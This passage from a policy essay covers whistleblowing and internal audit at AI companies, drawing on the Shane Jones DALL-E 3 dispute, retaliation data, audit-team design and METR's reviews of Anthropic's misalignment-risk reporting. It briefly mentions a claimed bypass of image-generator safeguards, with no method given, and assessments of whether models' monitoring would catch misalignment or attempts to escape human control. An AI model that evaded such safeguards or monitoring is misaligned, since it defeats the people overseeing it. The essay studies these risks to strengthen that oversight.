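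Kokotajlo kept his right to criticize OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined still barred him from revealing its secrets. Anyone who leaves an AI company to speak freely is likely to face the same limit. A former employee can say "I don't trust the company to handle this safely" but may not be able to describe the test result that led them to think so.

### Three disputes over warnings

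In December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, believed he had found a way around the safeguards on DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its products. He told Microsoft, which told him to report the problem to OpenAI. When he didn't hear back, he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. Jones says Microsoft's legal department told him to take the letter down, and he did.

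He then wrote to members of Congress and, in March 2024, to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. CNBC reported his claims that month and reproduced some of the disturbing images he described. OpenAI said that it had investigated and that his technique didn't bypass its safety systems. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns under its policies. After the CNBC story, it blocked some of the prompts.

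Jones may have been wrong about the particular flaw but right that the product made images it shouldn't. The press report seems to have achieved in days what three months of letters hadn't. SB 53 wouldn't have helped him even if it had existed then, because he worked in Washington State and the images were far from catastrophic.

Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, says the company fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on AI safety. He sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court in June 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his allegation that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and his supervisor, rejected safety measures that Elon Musk expected the company to have for its chatbot, Grok. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

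SB 53 wasn't yet in force when Kim lost his job, so he has to rely on older California law, which protects complaints about lawbreaking. This probably explains the wording of his suit, in which he says he warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". xAI's lawyers could answer that a prediction of future lawbreaking isn't a report of it. An employee who wants this protection is better off naming the law in the original warning, if there is a plausible one, because adding it after being fired is much harder.

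OpenAI's dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026 shows how hard retaliation is to prove. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about children's safety a few weeks earlier. OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, which she denies. The timing is suspicious, but a company must be able to dismiss a critic for unrelated misconduct. Only evidence from before she objected, such as messages, could show whether the company already had a complaint about her.

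### What whistleblowing costs

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. But among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

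That figure probably overstates the risk for most people who speak up, because the study covered employees who publicly exposed large frauds and left out anyone who quietly got a problem fixed. Surveys of ordinary staff cover many more people but rely on self-reports. In 2020 the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a research group, found that 79% of American employees who reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. The true rate is unlikely to have almost doubled in three years, so part of the rise may come from how people understood the question. "Retaliation" in such surveys can mean anything from being left out of meetings to being fired.

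Money seems to affect who speaks up. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government is often the customer and insiders can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. They exposed 14% in industries without that option. These industries differ in other ways, but the gap is large and fits the idea that people are more willing to risk their careers when they may be paid for it.

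An AI employee can seek an award from the SEC for exposing a fraud on investors, and might share in the money recovered if a company lied to the government about what it was selling. Nobody offers a comparable reward for warning that an AI model is dangerous. If the danger is lawful, the employee takes all the personal risk of reporting it, while other people benefit. The risk is greater for foreign workers on H-1B visas, which are common in the industry, because they generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new employer or another legal way to stay. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to forbid employers from using immigration status to retaliate.

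### The companies' case against public disclosure

AI companies have legitimate secrets. A description of how a model learned a dangerous skill may also show a competitor how to build the model. Companies already sue over such information. In June 2026, a judge dismissed xAI's suit accusing OpenAI of inducing a former xAI engineer to steal xAI's trade secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). That engineer wasn't a whistleblower, but a safety researcher who takes internal documents home may have trouble proving that they did so to report a safety concern.

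Security is a stronger reason for secrecy, and it is also why a company may delay publishing the technical details of an attack. The public needs to know when a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons have failed, but very few people need to know how they were defeated.

The most interesting objection to letting employees disclose on their own is that false alarms become more likely as more people are able to do so. Suppose 50 employees each see part of the evidence about a model, and each has a 2% chance in a given year of wrongly concluding that it is about to cause a disaster. If everyone who reaches that conclusion goes to the press, the chance of at least one false public alarm is about 64%. After a few false alarms, the public may ignore a real one.

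These are good reasons to try a regulator before a newspaper, since a regulator can keep a secret and ask the company for its side, but much weaker reasons to forbid public warnings altogether. A journalist can check a claim with other staff or by testing the product, as CNBC did with Jones's images. The Right to Warn signatories accepted that trade secrets need protection and asked for the freedom to share confidential information only when other routes had failed. The best way for companies to reduce leaks is to have someone with authority answer private warnings.

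### Leaving and staying

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, describes a surge of public attention to AI risk. It reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk.

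A few weeks later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio had endorsed the Right to Warn letter in 2024. David Robinson had announced his resignation from OpenAI five days before the essay.

The usual objection to this advice is that careless people will make the decisions if careful people leave. As the earlier example of ten reviewers showed, a few resignations can remove most of the doubters from a team. People who stay also see the test results, and SB 53's protections are most useful to someone with current information to report. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, did the opposite of Coxon and joined OpenAI's board.

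The value of staying depends on how easily the company could replace the person. If it could hire an equally careful researcher within three months, leaving would do its safety work little harm, and the main question would be what the departing researcher could achieve elsewhere. Leaving would do more harm if nobody else would raise the same objections and managers act on them. A senior researcher whose warnings the company always overrides may be useful to it mainly as evidence that it takes safety seriously.

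Staff can also speak publicly without resigning. In July 2026, according to Representative Whitesides's office, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. But the signatories included chief executives, so signing was unlikely to get anyone into trouble. Hubinger's estimate is better evidence of what employees can say, at least senior ones at Anthropic. A junior tester would need more courage to say that next week's launch is a mistake.

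Someone deciding whether to stay could list the serious objections they raised over the past year and what happened to each. If two of six changed a decision, the person is probably doing more good inside than a resignation letter would. If none did, and the company never explained why, Bengio's advice looks much better. It is easier to follow for someone who has legal advice, several months' savings and no new exit agreement to sign.

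## Testing whether the system works

Employees can find out what happened to the objections they raised, but the board needs a count of outcomes across the whole company. It can't safely rely on the managers who ruled on the objections to provide that count. Directors and regulators mostly receive policies, flowcharts and a statement that no reports are outstanding, all of which a company could produce even if nobody there answered safety concerns. The published ratings of whistleblowing policies rest on similar material.

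### The case for internal audit

*AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a permanent team that checks how well an AI company manages risk and reports directly to the board. The team is the third line in the three lines model, and senior management must not interfere with its work. The board needs this check because directors often work part-time and depend on what executives tell them, and an executive whose career would benefit from a launch may play down its dangers. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the risk estimates it gets from the chief risk officer. The team can also take reports from whistleblowers, such as the tester in the earlier example, whose complaint about a skipped test might otherwise go to the person who agreed to skip it.

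Schuett admits that internal audit is costly, slows work down and depends on auditors who are able and willing to find fault. There is also little empirical evidence for its benefits. In a survey of 51 experts, 86% agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should have an internal audit team, but this only shows that the idea is popular among those experts.

In 2023, Schuett found no public sign of an internal audit team at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, although Google's parent company, Alphabet, had one. Alphabet is so large that its team could spend a whole year on accounts and data centers without reviewing a model launch.

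### Designing the audit team

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the work auditors could do into three levels. They can check the model (whether its safeguards hold), the systems around it (whether monitoring raises an alarm and somebody responds) or the company's governance (who decides, who can object and what happens to objections). Governance audits are the cheapest because they mostly involve interviewing people and reading documents.

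They can also be falsely reassuring. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident procedures in 2017 but left a known software flaw unpatched until attackers used it. So if a file records that staff escalated a monitoring alarm, the auditor should also check the system log to see when the training run stopped.

Annual audits are normal for high-risk areas in other industries, and Gomez and colleagues think they suit governance because it changes slowly. Governance at AI companies seems to change faster than that. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, went from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026. Gomez and colleagues also cite an estimate of one major model release roughly every 110 days, so three releases could happen between annual audits. They suggest adding quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected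 happens. An override of the safety team seems a good reason for one.

The board also has to choose between employees and an outside firm.

| | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Knows how people really work and can see secrets safely | Outsiders may think the company is marking its own homework |
| Outside firm | Looks more independent and can start quickly | Needs access to secrets, and may also sell the company consulting |
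| In-house head with outside specialists | Combines inside knowledge with technical skills | Takes more coordination |

Gomez and colleagues favor an in-house head of audit who brings in specialists. This arrangement particularly suits audits of how a company handles concerns, because an employee can usually read legal files without endangering attorney-client privilege, and a specialist can judge whether a missing hacking test mattered. Auditors hired from the safety team should wait before reviewing safeguards they helped to build.

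The board should put the team's powers in writing before it needs them, for example:

> Internal audit may read any safety, legal or complaint record without permission from the team that holds it. Only the board's audit committee may appoint, pay or dismiss the head of internal audit.

### Tracing old concerns

The first test is to follow past concerns from the first message to the final decision. Test notes, team chats and comments on draft risk assessments are better places to start than the hotline's files, which contain only the concerns that reached the hotline. At Cruise, the first written reports to regulators didn't mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian, but an engineer had described the car's movement in a chat channel within hours of the crash.

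Suppose an auditor finds 40 serious concerns in last year's chats and test notes, and checks how far each one got.

| Stage | Concerns that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Someone noticed the danger | 40 | |
| Someone wrote a proper report | 30 | 75% |
| The report reached a person who could act | 27 | 90% |
| That person gave a decision with reasons | 12 | 44% |
| The company carried out the decision | 11 | 92% |

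Only 11 of the 40 concerns, or 28%, got through every stage of the process. This company would gain little from a better hotline, because nine in ten written reports already reach executives. Its main problem is executives who don't answer them. An auditor who started with the reports in the executives' inboxes would have missed 13 of the 40 concerns.

Rejecting a concern with reasons counts as a decision here, but accepting one only after the launch doesn't. The auditor should choose the sample and include concerns that would have delayed a launch or embarrassed an executive, since those are the most likely to go unresolved.

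### Comparing overrides with known disputes

If a company records every override, the auditor can check the record against a list of disputes compiled from other sources, such as messages, first drafts of risk assessments, resignation letters and press reports. Helen Toner did something similar as an OpenAI director when she asked for the paperwork behind the GPT-4 approvals.

Suppose the company's record lists 8 overrides. The auditor finds 10 without looking at the record, which contains 4 of them, or 40%. If the record also contains 40% of the overrides the auditor missed, the true total is about 20 (8 ÷ 0.4). The two lists together contain 14 different overrides, so about 6 are missing from both.

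This estimate is probably too low, because a bitter dispute is likely to appear on both lists and a quiet one on neither, which makes the record look more complete than it is. If the record is empty and several people can describe being overruled, an auditor hardly needs an estimate to see that disagreements are going unrecorded.

### Interviewing people who left

Former employees have less to lose by being frank. The auditor can ask them whom they told about a danger and what happened next. Some will be resentful or mistaken, so the auditor needs to check each answer against the company's records.

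The auditor should randomly select which former employees to interview, because those who left angrily are the easiest to find. If a fifth of all former employees saw somebody suppress a concern, an auditor who interviews three has about a 49% chance of reaching at least one of them, and an auditor who interviews ten has about an 89% chance.

The company may first have to release former staff from their confidentiality agreements so that they can speak to the auditor. Under the exit terms that OpenAI used until 2024, a former employee might reasonably have feared losing their shares if they answered honestly.

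### Sending test reports

An auditor can also send invented concerns through the reporting channel and see where they go. One or two directors should know about the exercise in advance. The reports have to be realistic, but they shouldn't accuse a real person or cause anyone to call the police. Staff should know that the company runs such tests, though not when.

The auditor needs to define success before sending a test report. Success might mean that the report reaches the head of the safety team within two working days with its main facts intact.

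If 17 of 20 test reports reach the right person in time, the success rate is 85%. With so few reports, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%, so the channel might fail to deliver more than one report in three in time, or only one in twenty. Even if all 20 arrived in time, the true rate could still be about 84%. Sending 200 reports with the same success rate would narrow the range to roughly 79% to 89%, but it would also overwhelm the compliance team, which would soon learn to recognize the fakes.

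The three failures are more informative. Suppose 5 of the 20 reports questioned a launch that senior management had already approved, and all three failures were among those 5. The channel then delivered all 15 of the other reports but only 2 of these 5. If failures were unrelated to the subject of the report, the chance of all three falling in that group would be less than 1%. A board that saw only the 85% figure would not know that the channel seems to fail when staff question their leaders.

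Test reports can't show whether management would delay a launch or whether a real employee would suffer for reporting. To check for retaliation, the auditor can spend a year comparing the pay, promotions and departures of people who made real reports with those of similar colleagues. When only a few people have made reports, this comparison will reveal obvious punishment but not a slightly smaller bonus.

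### What a low number of reports means

Two companies could each receive 4 serious safety reports in a year even if one had 5 serious problems and the other had 40. Staff would have reported 80% of the problems at the first company and 10% at the second.

An auditor can check whether staff report the dangers they know about by looking at problems that came to light in another way. After each incident, the auditor can ask who already knew about the danger and whether they told anyone. If staff knew about 10 of last year's problems beforehand and reported only 2, they are keeping quiet about most of the dangers they notice. They may be afraid or think that nobody would listen.

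If nobody knew about an issue, the company has a detection problem. Encouraging people to speak up won't fix it, because they can't report what they haven't seen. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed a gap in the company's classifiers that nobody there had noticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Several other measures help to separate safety from fear:

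- **Anonymous surveys.** These ask staff directly whether they could raise a concern safely, but frightened people may not answer. If half the staff respond and 80% of them say yes, while only 40% of the others would have, the true figure is 60%.
- **Named and anonymous reports.** If the share of reporters who give their names falls from 70% to 20%, trust has probably fallen too.
- **Differences between teams.** A team with three incidents and no reports needs a visit from the auditor.

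### The EU Code of Practice as a standard

Auditors need a standard to check a company against. One is Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice, under which a company should assign four kinds of responsibility for "systemic" risks, meaning the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.

| Responsibility | Who should have it | What an auditor can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The board, through a committee for example | When did the committee last change a decision? |
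| Ownership | Senior managers of the work that creates the risk | Who owns this risk, by name? |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who doesn't also run research or product development | Does this person's bonus depend on launches? |
| Assurance | Someone such as a head of internal audit, who reports to the board | Has this person ever given the board bad news? |

Under the Code, companies should also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Gomez and colleagues point out that the Code requires companies to report the results of their assurance work to the board but lets them choose who does it. An auditor at Anthropic might therefore ask whether the Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps approve launches, is also the board's main source of assurance about those launches.

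The same commitment calls for a healthy risk culture. Its examples include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, freedom to challenge decisions, and surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. It also mentions reporting channels that staff use, action on their reports, and no retaliation against people who take information about these risks to the authorities.

These are only examples, so a company that lacks one can still argue that it complies. They are still useful to an auditor, who can check most of them with the tests above. For example, if a company says it acts on reports, the auditor can ask for the dates.

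### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside evaluators have begun to check some of what AI companies say about their own risks. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, and its reviews have included criticism.

In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary of a staff survey. Anthropic's own reviewers could have found that mistake by comparing the summary with the answers.

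The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is more worrying. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

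A risk that is low because models are weak will rise as the models improve. If METR is right, Anthropic will increasingly need its monitoring, safeguards and staff warnings to work, but outsiders have little evidence so far that they would.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

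METR had much better access for its next assessment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August to October, Anthropic gave METR internal measurements, test scores for unreleased models and time with researchers. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster but hadn't doubled its speed, but in the unpublished version that METR read, it called it plausible that the speed had more than doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

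Comparing private and public versions of a document in this way would be a good regular task for an internal auditor as well.

The public can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies go faster. That concern is reasonable, given how dangerous a faster race could be, but a company could use the same argument to hide almost anything about its research.

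### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team ongoing access from inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace. Their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate.

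Altman had also promised "employee-like access" in September, but the program OpenAI announced in November is narrower. Each of its four assessors has a defined subject. METR is studying misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire is analyzing what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

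Apollo Research and Transluce have published more of their terms, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
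| What the company can remove | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor can publish | Its risk assessments, without a company veto | Two reports, including how removals affected them | A report on released models only, including whether removals affected its conclusions |

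Transluce has the right to take a dispute straight to the OpenAI board's safety committee. It will also give the committee its complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version, so directors can see what management preferred not to publish.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges adds that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. This is the stronger objection, because an embedded assessor needs the company's permission to be there, whereas a bank examiner's powers come from the law. Still, METR has published several conclusions that must have been unwelcome at Anthropic. I think its reviews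 are valuable as evidence but can't replace a regulator with the power to demand records.

### What assessors can see of a company's legal and escalation practice

The published assignments for assessors at OpenAI cover models, training and monitoring. None includes checking whether management listens to staff. For example, an assessor might discover that a safeguard failed in June without learning that a tester had warned about it in March.

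The rules on talking to employees make such discoveries harder. Apollo Research can speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to stay anonymous therefore can't rely on an embedded assessor to keep a report confidential. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

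OpenAI has some reason for these limits, since an employee may be mistaken or may reveal a secret in conversation. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Concerns often first appear there, so the assessors can't properly trace one from the beginning.

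Legal advice is even harder for outside assessors to see, because the company could lose legal privilege by showing it to them. They can still ask for facts that don't reveal the advice, such as when the safety team sent its question to a lawyer, when it got an answer and whether the launch went ahead in between.

METR may be able to examine more at Anthropic. When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he said their role would include verifying that a company follows its safety practices and reporting incidents. That could include checking how a company handles internal warnings, although METR's October and November reviews dealt with the risks from models and the speed of research.

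How a company handles warnings is also easier to check than most of what these assessors study. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because companies make few standardized, verifiable claims about risk, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. But checking whether anyone answered a tester's report before the launch requires no new science. A regulator could pick three old concerns, ask for the records of each, and see how long the company takes to find them.
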